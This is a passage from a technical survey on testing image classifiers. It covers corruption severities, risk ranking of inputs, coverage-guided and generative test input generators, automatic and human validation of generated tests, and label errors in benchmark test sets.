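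For a small classifier, the developer may be able to test every setting instead of searching selectively. Running 2,000 photographs through all 1,296 settings takes about 2.6 million classifications, or 43 minutes at 1,000 pictures a second, plus the time to alter the pictures. This requires no extra labels. A selective search is more useful for a large model or for more than four kinds of change.

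The developer should apply the changes in the order they would happen, with fog first, then motion blur, sensor noise, and file compression. Noise added before the blur will mostly disappear.

A high similarity score does not guarantee that the label is still correct. A small smudge over one digit of a speed limit sign barely changes SSIM but makes the sign unreadable. Moving the sign a few pixels can lower SSIM a lot without making it harder to read. The front also includes extreme settings, and Arif and colleagues leave open whether those are useful, so the developer still has to decide how extreme a setting to accept.

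### Setting the severity

Hendrycks and Dietterich describe their own severities as running from negligible to "pulverizing". An average over all five therefore probably includes some invalid inputs.

The most reliable way to set an upper limit on severity is to ask people. For each corruption, the developer shows them a sample of altered photographs, with the task's list of labels and a "cannot tell" option. Each person should see only one version of a photograph, because a clear copy gives away the answer to a blurred one. Suppose people correctly name 98% of the clear signs, and 98, 97, 96, 88 and 61% of the signs at fog severities 1 to 5. The developer could then keep severities 1 to 3 and drop 5. At severity 4, the developer could keep only the photographs that people can read, but those signs are easier, so the developer also has to score the clean versions of the same photographs.

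With 100 photographs per severity, checking all five levels of 15 corruptions would take 7,500 answers, far more than the road-sign budget of 2,000 labels. The developer can reduce this by checking severity 3 first. If people can read those photographs, the next level to check is 4 or 5, and otherwise 1 or 2. This takes at most three levels for each corruption, assuming that higher severities are always harder to read. The developer can save even more by dropping corruptions that will never occur in use, such as frosted glass for a road camera.

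The severities also have to resemble real conditions. A few dozen real foggy photographs are enough to compare roughly how far away a sign is readable in real and programmed fog. The average error should also reflect how common each severity is, although ImageNet-C weights them all equally. In the earlier example, the classifier's average error in fog was 43%. If severities 1 to 5 make up 50, 30, 15, 4 and 1% of real fog, the expected error is about 34%. The developer should report the result for each severity so that anyone can apply their own weights.

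### Predicting failures on real photographs

Robustness to programmed corruptions often doesn't carry over to collected photographs, but altered pictures may still help identify which inputs will fail in reality. Wei and colleagues tested this on 1,000 of the re-photographed ImageNet pictures, with 54 combinations of light and camera settings for pictures shown on a screen and 162 for prints.

One study tested 44 classifiers, using for each only the pictures it classified correctly in their original form. The researchers applied nine corruptions to each picture at severities 2 and 4, then averaged the probability that the classifier gave to the right label across the 18 altered versions. A low average marks the picture as risky. The researchers then checked how many of the real failures a tester would catch by photographing only the riskiest 20% again.

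The table gives the share of real failures found under mild conditions, which are those where the classifiers were on average at least 40% accurate:

| How the tester ranks the pictures | Photographed from a screen | Photographed from prints |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 20% | 20% |
| Confidence on the original picture | 58% | 36% |
| Average over 18 flips, shifts, zooms, rotations and brightness curves | 60% | 37% |
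| Average over 18 corruptions | 67% | 45% |

About 17% of the pictures failed in the mild screen conditions. At that rate, 67 out of 400 pictures would fail, and a tester who photographs 80 would find about 45 of the failures with the corruption ranking, 39 with the confidence ranking and 13 by choosing at random. In the mild print conditions, 36% of the pictures failed, so no choice of 20% could include them all. The best possible result there was 64%, so 45% is better than it first seems.

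The ranking works because it carries information about the individual picture. When Wei and colleagues gave each picture the score of another picture from the same class, most of the advantage disappeared. On the screen photographs, the chance that a failing picture ranked as riskier than a surviving one fell from about 85% to 55%, where random ranking would give 50%. This fits Zhong and colleagues' finding that some pictures are much more fragile than others.

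Simpler versions did nearly as well. One counted how many of the 18 altered copies the classifier still got right, and it found 65% of the screen failures and 44% of the print failures. Another used only the nine corruptions at severity 4 and found 67% and 46%. Using a single corruption was sometimes worse than using plain confidence, so the developer should use several.

The study has several limits. The advantage nearly vanished in the harsher conditions because almost every picture failed, leaving little to rank. All the results come from one pool of pictures, classifiers and camera settings. Wei and colleagues first explored the method on the same pictures they report results for, although they got similar gains on the other half of the pool. People have not finished checking that the re-photographed pictures are still recognizable, so some "failures" may be unreadable pictures. The 20%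 budget leaves out the computation needed to run the classifier on 18 extra copies of each picture, but that is small compared with the work of taking photographs. The photographs change only light and camera, so the study gives no evidence about snow, foreign signs or a new hospital.

The method ranks pictures by risk, so the riskiest ones are a biased sample, like ImageNet-A, and accuracy on them does not estimate accuracy on the whole set. Suppose the road-sign developer wants to test the newer camera on 1,000 signs but can only revisit 280. The developer could photograph the riskiest 200, to find many errors to study, and a random 80 of the other 800, to estimate accuracy on the rest. If the classifier gets 60% of the risky signs and 95% of the random ones right, its estimated accuracy on all 1,000 is $0.2\times60+0.8\times95=88\%$. The plain average over the 280 photographs would be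 only 70%, because risky signs are overrepresented among them.

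## Generating new test inputs with search and generative models

In the methods described so far, the developer picks an alteration, such as fog, and applies it to every photograph. A test input generator instead tries many changes to one input or a small group of inputs and keeps the changes that bring the network closer to a mistake.

The developer supplies starting inputs, called seeds, and a set of allowed changes. The generator also needs a score to improve and a rule for recognising a wrong answer. The usual rule is that a changed input keeps its seed's label, as a foggy copy of a photograph does. Researchers disagree most about the score, because it determines which failures the generator finds. Generated failures are a biased sample whichever score is used, as are the images in ImageNet-A.

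### Neuron coverage

Testers of ordinary software measure code coverage, the share of a program's code that runs at least once during the tests, because a test can't reveal a bug in code that never runs. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) found in *DeepXplore* that this measure is useless for neural networks. For most of the systems they tested, a single random input made all the code run but activated fewer than 10% of the neurons.

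They proposed neuron coverage instead. A neuron counts as covered if its output $\phi_n(x)$ exceeds a threshold $t$ for at least one input $x$ in the test set $T$. With $N$ as the set of all neurons,

$$\mathrm{NC}(T)=\frac{|\{n\in N:\ \phi_n(x)>t\ \text{for some}\ x\in T\}|}{|N|}.$$

Suppose a network has 50 neurons. One photograph pushes 12 of them above the threshold, and another pushes 10, including 7 of the same ones. Together they cover 15 neurons, or 30%.

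Pei and colleagues argued that low neuron coverage leaves much of what a network has learned untested. In their example, one neuron responds to noses and another to the colour red, and a network that sorts pictures into faces and cars mistakes a clown's red nose for a car. But neuron coverage counts neurons one at a time, so a test set with an ordinary face and a red car covers both neurons without containing a red nose.

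DeepXplore is a tool that needs several networks trained for the same task. It starts from an input that all of them classify the same way, then changes it step by step to make one network give a different output from the others and to activate neurons that no test has covered yet. When the outputs differ, at least one network is wrong, so nobody has to label the input. The method misses mistakes that all the networks share. In one case, a steering network correctly turned left for a road image but turned right, into the guardrail, for a slightly darker copy.

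On 15 networks, DeepXplore found about one failure per second on an ordinary laptop. Its inputs had 34.4% higher neuron coverage than the same number of random inputs, as expected from a tool that maximises coverage. Retraining gave stronger evidence that the inputs were useful, since networks trained on them gained up to 3% more accuracy than networks trained on as many random or adversarial inputs.

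*Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes several later, more detailed measures based on each neuron's lowest and highest output on the training data. Suppose a neuron's training outputs run from 0 to 10, and four test inputs give 1, 3, 9 and 12.

| Measure | What it counts | Result for this neuron |
|---|---|---|
| k-multisection coverage | Equal sections of the training range that the tests reach (here, 5 sections) | 3 of 5 |
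| Neuron boundary coverage | Regions below and above the training range that the tests reach | 1 of 2 |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | Only the region above the training range | 1 of 1 |

Top-k coverage counts the neurons that were among the $k$ most active in their layer for at least one input. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) also describes measures for pairs of neurons in neighbouring layers, such as whether a sign change in one neuron changes the sign of the other.

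Invalid test inputs can raise coverage. In a digit-recognition network with 52 neurons, Dola and colleagues found that the DeepXplore inputs their filter accepted as valid covered 36 neurons, and adding the rejected inputs raised the total to 42. A generator that maximises coverage can therefore raise its score by producing unreadable pictures. Boundary coverage makes this problem worse because it counts only neuron outputs that the training data never produced.

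The link between coverage and robustness is also weak, as *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports. Huang, Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this criticism in *Hierarchical Distribution-Aware Testing of Deep Learning* (2022) but add that coverage may still help a search find more varied failures. Guo, Tao and colleagues surveyed 89 papers in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) and still listed the relation between coverage and the goals of testing as an open problem.

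*FuzzInsight* (Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner, 2026) compared seven coverage scores as guides for the same search. The search program altered correctly classified pictures with effects such as fog, rain and blur, kept the copies that raised the score, and saved those the network misclassified. Three of the scores counted neurons, and the other four measured how far an input's features lay from those of the training data. Of these four, latent space class dispersion took the least computation. It is the average distance between the test inputs and the centre of their class in the network's last layer.

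Retraining on the saved failures helped about equally whichever score had guided the search, but running times ranged from about 2 hours for latent space class dispersion to 19 hours for neuron coverage and 52 hours for k-multisection coverage. All 84 set-ups used a coverage score, so the study has no unguided search for comparison. Similar gains from such different scores may mean that most of the improvement came from the fog, rain and blur. A developer who wants a score to vary the search can therefore use one that runs quickly. A reviewer shouldn't accept a high coverage figure as evidence that a test set is thorough.

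### Failures that are likely under the training distribution

Dola and colleagues wanted generators to find only failures that resemble the training data, so they built a filter from a variational autoencoder (VAE), a pair of networks trained on the classifier's training data. The encoder compresses a picture into a short list of numbers called a latent vector, and the decoder rebuilds the picture from it. A VAE trained only on digits rebuilds digits well and other pictures badly, so the filter rejects any input that the VAE is unlikely to rebuild.

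To set the cut-off, Dola and colleagues took a second dataset with the same picture size but unrelated categories. They chose the cut-off that best separated the two datasets, counting both rejected valid pictures and accepted invalid ones as errors. By this standard, an average of 42% of the inputs from three earlier tools were invalid, and in the worst case all of them were. Dola and colleagues then added the VAE's estimate to the generator's score to search for inputs that are both likely and wrongly classified.

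The cut-off is the weak point because it separates digits from images in an unrelated dataset and was not tuned on strange but readable digits, which may fall on either side. The 42% is therefore the share of inputs that a VAE classes as unlike its training data, and some of them may be readable.

Huang and colleagues also use a VAE, but to decide where to search. Their method has three stages:

1. The VAE's encoder compresses the data, and a density estimate shows which kinds of picture are common.
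2. The program gives each possible seed a score for how common it is and another for how fragile it seems. It multiplies the two and keeps the highest products. Suppose seed A scores 0.8 for commonness and 0.3 for fragility, and seed B scores 0.4 and 0.9. The products are 0.24 and 0.36, so the program tests B first.
3. A genetic algorithm searches for small changes to each seed that make the network fail.

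The program can estimate fragility without a full search by checking how close the network's output for the seed is to its output for any picture with another label. Across five datasets, the correlation between this distance and the measured robustness around the seeds was 0.56 to 0.79.

In the third stage, no pixel may change by more than a limit $r$, which is at most half the smallest distance between two pictures with different labels. For CIFAR-10, $r$ is only 0.03 of the brightness range. If $f_i(x')$ is the probability the network gives label $i$ for the altered picture $x'$, and $y$ is the right label, the search first maximises

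$$\mathcal{J}=\max_{i\neq y}\big(f_i(x')-f_y(x')\big),$$

which is above 0 when the network is wrong. Once most of the candidates are failures, the score also rewards similarity to the seed, and if too many candidates stop failing, the program drops that second goal for a while. Without this switching, a strong weight on similarity left no failures at all. With it, about 60% of the candidates were still failures.

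Huang and colleagues report that their method found failures with less noticeable changes to the input than rival tools did, and that retraining on these failures improved robustness more. But the changes are nearly invisible, so the method is closer to adversarial testing, with more weight on common inputs. The road-sign developer would learn which ordinary daytime photographs the network misclassifies after tiny changes, but nothing about how it handles snow. If the mix of signs changes after release, the method's estimate of which inputs are common will also be out of date.

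### DistXplore and failures spread over many distributions

Wang and colleagues object to discarding unfamiliar inputs. As evidence against Dola and colleagues, they show pictures that the VAE filter rejects but a person can still read.

Neither a VAE nor a person's ability to read an image can show whether that input will ever occur. People can read an upside-down speed limit sign, so it is valid by that standard, but a developer has little reason to test one. Snow-covered signs may be common in January even though a VAE rates them as unlike its training data. The written description of where and when people will use the model is a better way to decide such cases.

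Wang and colleagues also object that many generators keep finding the same kind of failure. DistXplore therefore changes a whole group of pictures, or test suite, at once. Suppose it starts from 100 training pictures of the digit 3, with 8 as the target class. It makes 100 altered copies of the suite, using changes such as rotation, shifting and brightness. For each copy, it computes the MMD, the kernel-based distance between two samples, between the network's label scores for the altered 3s and its scores for 100 training pictures of 8s. A small MMD means that the network scores the altered 3s, as a group, much like real 8s.

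In each round, the program then keeps the best suite unchanged and makes each new one by picking two good suites, swapping some of their pictures and altering a few more. After at most 30 rounds, it returns the suite with the smallest MMD. With ten classes, each class can be the source for nine targets, so testing one network takes 90 runs.

For retraining, Wang and colleagues want suites at many distances from many classes. They divide the MMD values for each target into $k$ intervals and define the diversity of the suites from one source class as

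$$\mathrm{Div}=\frac{\text{number of intervals reached, summed over all target classes}}{\text{number of target classes}\times k}.$$

With nine targets and ten intervals, suites that reach six intervals for each of five targets score $30/90$, or 0.33. The MMD falls during a run, and Wang and colleagues save a suite from each interval it passes through instead of aiming the program at each interval separately.

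In tests on 10 networks and four image datasets, DistXplore found on average more than twice as many failures as the best of 14 other tools, and in less time. But its counts aren't comparable with those of the tools that stay close to the training data. Those tools' counts were always below 100 and nearly match the percentage of seeds that failed (for example, 97.4 failures at a success rate of 97%). They seem to have saved one failure per seed from about 100 seeds, while DistXplore counted every failure from all its rounds.

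Wang and colleagues care more about whether a detector can catch the failures. They used Attack as Defense, which flags an input if a small attack easily changes the network's answer. The table shows the share of failures it caught for four of the ten networks:

| Network and dataset | DistXplore | PGD, an adversarial attack | Search guided by k-multisection coverage | Huang and colleagues' method |
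|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, MNIST | 68% | 100% | 81% | 99% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 59% | 95% | 77% | 89% |
| ResNet-20, SVHN (house numbers) | 44% | 97% | 90% | 65% |
| Inception-v3, CIFAR-10 | 27% | 84% | 49% | 56% |

In their introduction, Wang and colleagues give the shares as 66% for DistXplore and almost 100% for adversarial attacks. Their detailed results range from 24% to 68% for DistXplore, with an average of 43%, and from 35% to 100% for the attacks. The advantage is real, but the introduction's figures don't describe it well. A different detector, Dissector, still separated DistXplore's failures from ordinary inputs fairly well, scoring between 0.82 and 0.97, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

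While it runs, DistXplore checks validity only by limiting how many pixels may change and by how much. Wang and colleagues later reviewed 10,000 failures per network by hand and found 95.3% to 98.7% of them valid, depending on the dataset. This is strong support if the judging was sound, but the article does not describe the judges.

To measure the benefit of retraining, Wang and colleagues collected 36,000 new inputs that the original networks misclassified, 9,000 from each of four types of tool, including DistXplore itself. Networks retrained on DistXplore's suites classified 54% to 99% of these inputs correctly, on average 5.2 points more than after retraining with the best other tool for each network.

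The 5.2-point figure should be read with caution because, for VGG16 on CIFAR-10, the reported overall accuracy is 83%, but the accuracies on the four types of failure (59%, 75%, 38% and 83%) average 64%. DistXplore still does better on the separate figures, even when its own type of failure is excluded, averaging 65% compared with 59% for the best other tool.

Varying the target classes mattered more than varying the MMD values. When Wang and colleagues used all the target classes but only one MMD interval for each, accuracy fell by 2 to 8 points. When they used many intervals but a single target class, it fell by 10 to 21 points. Every picture in the retraining test came from a generator, so the results do not show that the retrained networks would do better on real photographs from a new place.

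### Searching the latent space of a generative model

Rotation and brightness can't turn one teddy bear into a different one. A generative model can, because a small change to its latent vector may alter the object's shape, pose or background. Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, compared three kinds of generative model using the same search for all of them:

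- A VAE, which starts from the encoded version of a real test picture.
- A generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network learns to make pictures that another cannot tell from real ones. It starts from random numbers and a requested label.
- A diffusion model, which turns noise into a picture in many small steps, guided by a written prompt. Maryam and colleagues adapted Stable Diffusion, a public model, to each dataset.

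The search works on one seed at a time. If the classifier already gets the seed wrong, the program drops it. Otherwise it makes 25 copies of the latent vector, adds random noise to each, and turns them into pictures. If $\sigma_i(x)$ is the classifier's confidence in label $i$ for picture $x$, the score is

$$\text{fitness}(x)=\sigma_{\text{expected}}(x)-\max_{i\neq\text{expected}}\sigma_i(x).$$

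Suppose the classifier gives a picture 70% for pizza and 20% for the next label. The fitness is 0.70 − 0.20 = 0.50. If a later version gets 45% for pizza and 48% for another label, the fitness is −0.03 and the search has found a failure. Until it finds one, each round keeps the ten vectors with the lowest fitness and fills the other 15 places by joining parts of two survivors and adding noise. If a round brings no improvement, the program doubles the size of the noise. It keeps every number within the range seen in the model's training and stops after 250 rounds if it hasn't found a failure.

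Maryam and colleagues then recruited 364 online workers to judge the failures. Two workers labeled each picture or marked it "not valid", and a picture counted as valid only if both gave it a label. The table shows the results for the larger of two starting noise sizes, from 100 seeds per model and task. Each cell gives the number of failures, how many of those were valid, and how many of the valid ones kept the right label.

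| Task | VAE | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 99, 73, 36 | 96, 67, 42 | 87, 35, 12 |
| SVHN house numbers | 66, 26, 8 | 83, 30, 15 | 95, 22, 4 |
| CIFAR-10 objects | 39, 12, 4 | 69, 22, 5 | 87, 54, 37 |
| ImageNet teddy bears | 14, 14, 9 | 85, 71, 23 | 87, 82, 46 |
| ImageNet pizzas | 25, 20, 15 | 99, 86, 44 | 73, 73, 63 |

Almost every usable seed led to a failure, so the number of failures alone is not very informative about a classifier. Of the 1,104 failures in the table, people confirmed the right label for 363, about a third. In many of the others, the picture may have changed class, making the classifier's answer correct.

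The diffusion model was clearly best on CIFAR-10 and the ImageNet tasks, and the simpler models were better on digits. Maryam and colleagues suggest that a model trained on colour pictures adapted poorly to grey MNIST digits. They write that the diffusion model produced up to 32 times as many label-preserving tests as the GAN on CIFAR-10, but the counts are 37 and 5, about seven times as many.

Some labels may have been wrong from the start. For the GAN and the diffusion model, the seed's label is the one the program requested, and only the classifier checked it. If the classifier makes the same mistake as the generative model, the search begins with a mislabelled picture. Having people check the seeds first would fix this with little effort, since there are only 100 per task.

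The diffusion model produced a larger share of usable tests than the GAN but took much more computing time. On CIFAR-10, it took about 1.9 seconds per picture and needed about 14 rounds of 25 pictures to find each failure, or 11 minutes. Only 37 of its 87 failures were usable, so each usable test took about 26 minutes, compared with about 15 seconds for the GAN. But people had to judge about 14 of the GAN's failures to find each usable one, and only 2.4 of the diffusion model's. The diffusion model is therefore the better choice when people's time is scarcer than computing time.

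Maryam and colleagues found no clear evidence that larger noise harmed validity or labels overall, but on images of house numbers, the diffusion model produced 15 usable tests with the smaller noise and 4 with the larger.

### Generators published in 2026

Newer generators mostly try to get more usable tests from the same effort. Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, pull each latent vector $w$ towards the average vector $\bar w$ before drawing the picture:

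$$w'=\bar w+\psi\,(w-\bar w).$$

Setting $\psi=1$ changes nothing, and smaller values give more typical pictures. On MNIST, people accepted 11 of 25 failures at $\psi=1$ and 20 of 25 at $\psi=0.6$. The accepted pictures also became more alike, as their average visual difference fell from 0.194 to 0.152. On clothing pictures, people already accepted 23 of 25 failures at $\psi=1$, so there was little to gain.

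Pulling towards the average is a milder version of Dola and colleagues' filter, with the same drawback of making unusual but valid inputs rarer. Merabishvili and colleagues also tried lowering $\psi$ only as far as each seed needed. On MNIST this gave 15 accepted failures from 161 seeds, compared with 11 from 504 without the pull, and the pictures were more varied. With only 25 pictures per setting, small differences between settings mean little.

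Duan, Dwyer and Yang (2026), in *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks*, avoid the long search. Their tool, LATTE, encodes a seed and an example from another class, called an anchor, as latent vectors and moves the seed's vector part of the way towards the anchor's. It then replaces each part of the new vector with the nearest entry in a fixed list that the generative model learned in training, which helps keep the picture plausible. Each pair of seed and anchor gives one test picture, whereas Maryam and colleagues' search generates 25 in every round.

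Duan and colleagues report that their method finds more failures, and more varied ones, than three earlier latent-space tools. They count any change in the network's answer as a failure, but acknowledge that such a change does not prove an error. For example, a picture of an 8 that has moved towards a 9 may have become a 9. They check how far the pictures have drifted by comparing features, but this does not replace asking a person to read the digit.

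Vekariya and colleagues address a different source of waste, the choice of seeds. Many generators keep reusing the few seeds that give quick results, but the road-sign developer would learn about only seven signs from a thousand failures generated from seven photographs. Under the selection rule used in TensorFuzz, an earlier tool, only 7% of the available seeds led to any failure, and under the rule used in DeepHunter, another tool, 65% did. Vekariya and colleagues limit how often the program may alter copies of the same seed, to 100 times by default, and with their method 78% of the seeds led to a failure.

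After retraining on some of these failures, networks gained 77.5 points of accuracy on average on held-out failures and lost only 0.37 points on the ordinary test set. The gain is large partly because the program saves only pictures that the original network gets wrong, so accuracy on them starts near zero. Here too, all the failures from one seed belong on the same side of the split.

Suppose the developer of the road-sign classifier generates 200 failures from held-out photographs and asks two people to judge each one. That takes 400 answers, a fifth of the labelling budget. If a third of the failures are usable, about 67 remain. If many of those show signs against a dark background, the developer has a reason to photograph real signs at dusk and measure how often the classifier fails on them.

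## Checking that test inputs are valid and correctly labelled

A failure count is only meaningful if every test picture has a right answer and the tester knows it. Generated pictures often don't meet this condition, because a search can smear the digit 5 until nobody can read it, or turn it into a 1 that the classifier reads correctly but is still labelled 5.

### Validators built from autoencoders

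Some programs try to detect invalid images automatically. The two best known use a variational autoencoder (VAE) trained on the classifier's training data and reject any image that the VAE reconstructs poorly. They differ mainly in how they set the cut-off for reconstruction error.

DAIV (distribution-aware input validation), the filter by Dola and colleagues, uses an unrelated dataset to set its cut-off. Its decoder returns a mean and a spread for each pixel, which together give a probability for the original picture, and DAIV rejects pictures whose probability is too low. With handwritten digits as the valid data and clothing as the unrelated dataset, DAIV wrongly rejected less than 1.5% of the digits and wrongly accepted less than 1.5% of the clothing. With house numbers as the valid data and CIFAR-10 as the unrelated dataset, the error rates reached 6.2%.

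Two datasets are not always this easy to separate. Dola and colleagues warn that a VAE trained on CIFAR-10 can assign higher likelihood to images of house numbers than to its own training images. They chose their two datasets partly to avoid this problem.

Stocco, Weiss and colleagues (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, built SelfOracle to warn a self-driving car that its surroundings no longer resembled its training data. In a simulator it predicted 77% of crashes and departures from the road, up to six seconds ahead. SelfOracle needs no unrelated dataset. It measures the average squared pixel error between each training picture and its reconstruction, then fits a gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive numbers, to those errors. The developer chooses an acceptable false-alarm rate $\varepsilon$, and the cut-off is

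$$\theta=F^{-1}(1-\varepsilon),$$

where $F$ is the cumulative gamma distribution. In an example from Stocco and colleagues, the fitted curve has shape 15 and rate 392, so the mean error is about 0.038. Accepting 1% false alarms puts the cut-off at about 0.065, and accepting 0.01% puts it at about 0.086. The false-alarm rate covers only ordinary pictures. It gives no information about how many unreadable ones will get through.

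Both programs test whether an image resembles the training data, not whether a person can recognise what it shows. A VAE trained on a very varied collection may reconstruct a meaningless image accurately because the image consists of familiar textures and edges. Neither program checks the label, so a 5 that has been altered into a clear 1 but is still labelled 5 passes easily, because the training data contain many clear 1s.

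### How the validators compare with people

Riccio and Tonella compared both validators with human judgement. They ran five generators against classifiers for MNIST digits, house numbers and ImageNet, starting from images of a 5 for the two digit tasks and of a pizza for ImageNet. Each generator made 100 misclassified images per digit task. Only four of the generators could run on ImageNet, and each made 20 misclassified images. The researchers recruited 220 online workers and had two of them judge each image.

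The validators accepted 84% of the pictures on average, and agreed with people 78% of the time. Riccio and Tonella call this a good match. Their own counts suggest otherwise. Pairs of workers agreed on the validity of 914 pictures and accepted 819 of them, so a program that accepted everything would have been right 90% of the time. Pooled over the same pictures, SelfOracle was right 81% of the time and DAIV 70%. (The 78% gives each dataset equal weight, although ImageNet supplied only 70 of the 914 pictures.)

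The validators' main problem was that they mostly rejected usable tests. DAIV rejected 256 of these pictures, of which people had accepted 216, and SelfOracle rejected 136, of which people had accepted 107. The validators might be more useful on a pool with many more bad pictures.

The generator DeepJanus redraws a digit as a set of curves and bends them, which turned the coloured house numbers into black-and-white outlines. People agreed on 76 of these pictures and recognised a house number in 46 of them. DAIV rejected all 76, and SelfOracle accepted only one, which people had rejected.

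The opposite mistake occurred with Sinvad, which changes the latent vector of a generative model. Both validators accepted all 20 of its altered pizza images. The workers agreed on only ten, and in four of those they saw no real object. Riccio and Tonella describe such an image as an incoherent patch of disparate elements.

### From reported failures to true errors

A valid test input also needs a correct label. The table shows the results for the house numbers, with the last column calculated from Riccio and Tonella's percentages. Every picture started as a 5 that the classifier read correctly and ended as a reported failure.

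| Generator | What it changes | Pictures the two workers agreed on, of 100 | Valid | Valid and still a 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | Pixels, through light, patches and blocks | 68 | 52 | 41 |
| DLFuzz | Pixels, through faint noise | 73 | 70 | 35 |
| Sinvad | Latent vector | 74 | 67 | 6 |
| Feature Perturbations | Early layers of a generative model | 75 | 61 | 28 |
| DeepJanus | Curves that draw the digit | 76 | 46 | 4 |
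| All five | | 366 | 296 | 114 |

Of 100 reported failures on which the workers agreed, about 81 were valid, and only 38% of those kept their label, which leaves about 31 true errors. Sinvad looks good if the tester checks only validity, but poor if the tester also checks the label. The problem was milder on ImageNet, where at least 83% of valid pictures kept their label for every generator. On MNIST, the two generators that use generative models kept the label for only 54% and 58% of valid pictures. Maryam and colleagues likewise confirmed about a third of their failures, including those from a diffusion model.

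The count of 31 may be slightly too low because it leaves out errors on pictures that are no longer 5s. For example, if a 5 has become a 3 and the classifier answers 8, the classifier is wrong but the error isn't counted. The tester can find these errors by comparing the classifier's answer with the label people gave instead of the seed's label. People's labels also matter for retraining. If a developer retrained the network on the 296 valid house numbers and labelled them all as 5s, about 61% of the labels would be wrong.

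These results come from one starting label per task and from classifiers that were already old in 2022, so the 31% figure will not transfer to road signs. Road-sign test inputs probably still need to be checked, though.

### A protocol for human assessors

The following procedure combines Riccio and Tonella's design with some improvements from later work:

1. Write the rules down, with example pictures, and train the assessors on them.
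2. Show each picture to two people who work separately. Hide the original picture, its label and the classifier's answer.
3. Offer every label in the task, plus "not a road sign" and "cannot tell".
4. Mix in some easy pictures as attention checks, and drop the answers of anyone who fails them.
5. Send every disagreement to a third person, who does not see the first two answers. If no two people agree, mark the picture as unclear.
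6. Freeze the labels before comparing them with the classifier's answers.

With ten digits and one "invalid" option, a worker who clicks at random passes a single attention check about 9% of the time, and two checks less than 1% of the time. Riccio and Tonella used one check per survey and admitted only workers whose earlier work had an approval rate above 95%. ImageNet's 1,000 classes were too many to list, so they had workers choose from the expected class, the classifier's answer, "another real-world object" and "no real-world objects". The two named classes are hints, and a worker who is unsure may choose one of them.

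The sixth step comes from *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026). Two people labelled a model's answers without knowing which version had produced them, and a third person settled 99 disagreements.

Agreement between assessors needs a correction for chance. If two people each accept 90% of pictures at random, they will agree on 82% of them. Cohen's kappa makes this correction:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

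where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. If the same two people agree on 91% of pictures, kappa is $(0.91-0.82)/0.18=0.5$, which is only moderate.

People without specialist knowledge can check images of digits and stop signs, but some tasks need experts. *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* describes a company that inspects power poles for defects. The company used a generative model to add Canadian rain, fog and snow to photographs from South Korea. After about three hours of training, two labellers compared each altered picture with its original, reaching an agreement (kappa) of 0.69. They could spot a distorted pole but could not tell whether a cracked insulator was still cracked, so the company's experts reviewed every picture the labellers had accepted. Only 54.2% of the pictures were valid.

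The same research reduces some of this work with a small classifier trained on 13 measures of the difference between each altered picture and its original. People label only the pictures on which the classifier's confidence is low. On the power-pole pictures, people labelled 19.5% of the set and the combined labels were 96% accurate. Human labels count as correct by definition, so the classifier was wrong on about 5% of the pictures it labelled alone. On CIFAR-10, people had to label almost half the set to reach 96% accuracy.

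### What happens to the disagreements

Riccio and Tonella discarded every picture on which the two workers disagreed about validity. For house numbers, that was 134 of 500 pictures (27%). Confirmed errors made up 31% of the remaining reported failures. Reporting only that figure leaves out the possible range, from 23% if none of the discarded pictures were true errors to 50% if all of them were.

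Discarding collected photographs that labellers disagree about can also raise the measured accuracy. Suppose two people label 500 photographs of snowy signs and agree on 440, of which the classifier gets 396 right, or 90%. A third person then settles the other 60, and the classifier gets 33 of them right, so its accuracy on all 500 is 85.8%. People tend to disagree about the harder photographs, so removing them makes the snow test easier. If the tester does not clean the ID set in the same way, the measured effect of snow will be too small.

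Asking a third person to settle disagreements adds relatively few answers. Two answers for each of the 200 generated road signs come to 400, and if people disagree on 27% of the signs, a third opinion on those adds 54. The report should give the number of signs that stay unclear separately.

### Label errors in collected test sets

Real photographs are usually valid test inputs, but their labels may be wrong. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), a program flagged suspicious labels in ten well-known test sets and people checked them. On average across the sets, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong.

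The figure for ImageNet now looks much higher. For *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) had seven trained people relabel all 50,000 validation pictures. About 12% of the original labels were wrong, including those on the 3.8% of pictures that show nothing from any of the 1,000 classes and are therefore invalid for the task. A third of the pictures show objects from several classes, so a classifier could be marked wrong for naming the keyboard in a picture labelled as a computer mouse. Some corrections took research. One snake was labelled as a Saharan viper until the annotators traced the photograph to a biologist in Utah and found that it was a sidewinder.

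The wrong labels lowered some models' measured accuracy more than others'. With the new labels and without the invalid pictures, GPT-5.4's accuracy rose from 72.5% to 77.6%, while EVA-02, a classifier trained on ImageNet, stayed at about 91.3%, presumably because it had learned the same labelling habits from its training data. Part of GPT-5.4's gain comes from a more lenient scoring rule, which now accepts any of a picture's correct labels.

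Natural robustness tests inherit these problems. Volkov and colleagues took pictures on which two quite different models, GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2-g, gave the same answer, and counted how often the dataset's label contradicted both. On ImageNet with the new labels this is rare, so they attribute the excess in other datasets to bad labels:

| Test set | Label contradicts both models | Same measure on relabelled ImageNet | Estimated wrong labels |
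|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 11.2% | 4.7% | 436 of 10,000 |
| ImageNet-A | 14.8% | 2.6% | 433 of 7,500 |
| ImageNet-R | 5.0% | 3.0% | 456 of 30,000 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 13.4% | 4.7% | 2,861 of 50,889 |
| ObjectNet | 9.0% | 5.3% | 436 of 18,574 |

Volkov and colleagues call these estimates lower bounds, assuming that the two models behave the same way on every dataset. This is a strong assumption for tests designed to make models behave differently. Two models can make the same mistake on a strange sketch, and ImageNet-A consists of photographs that classifiers get wrong. The estimates are better used to decide where to check for invalid or mislabelled inputs.

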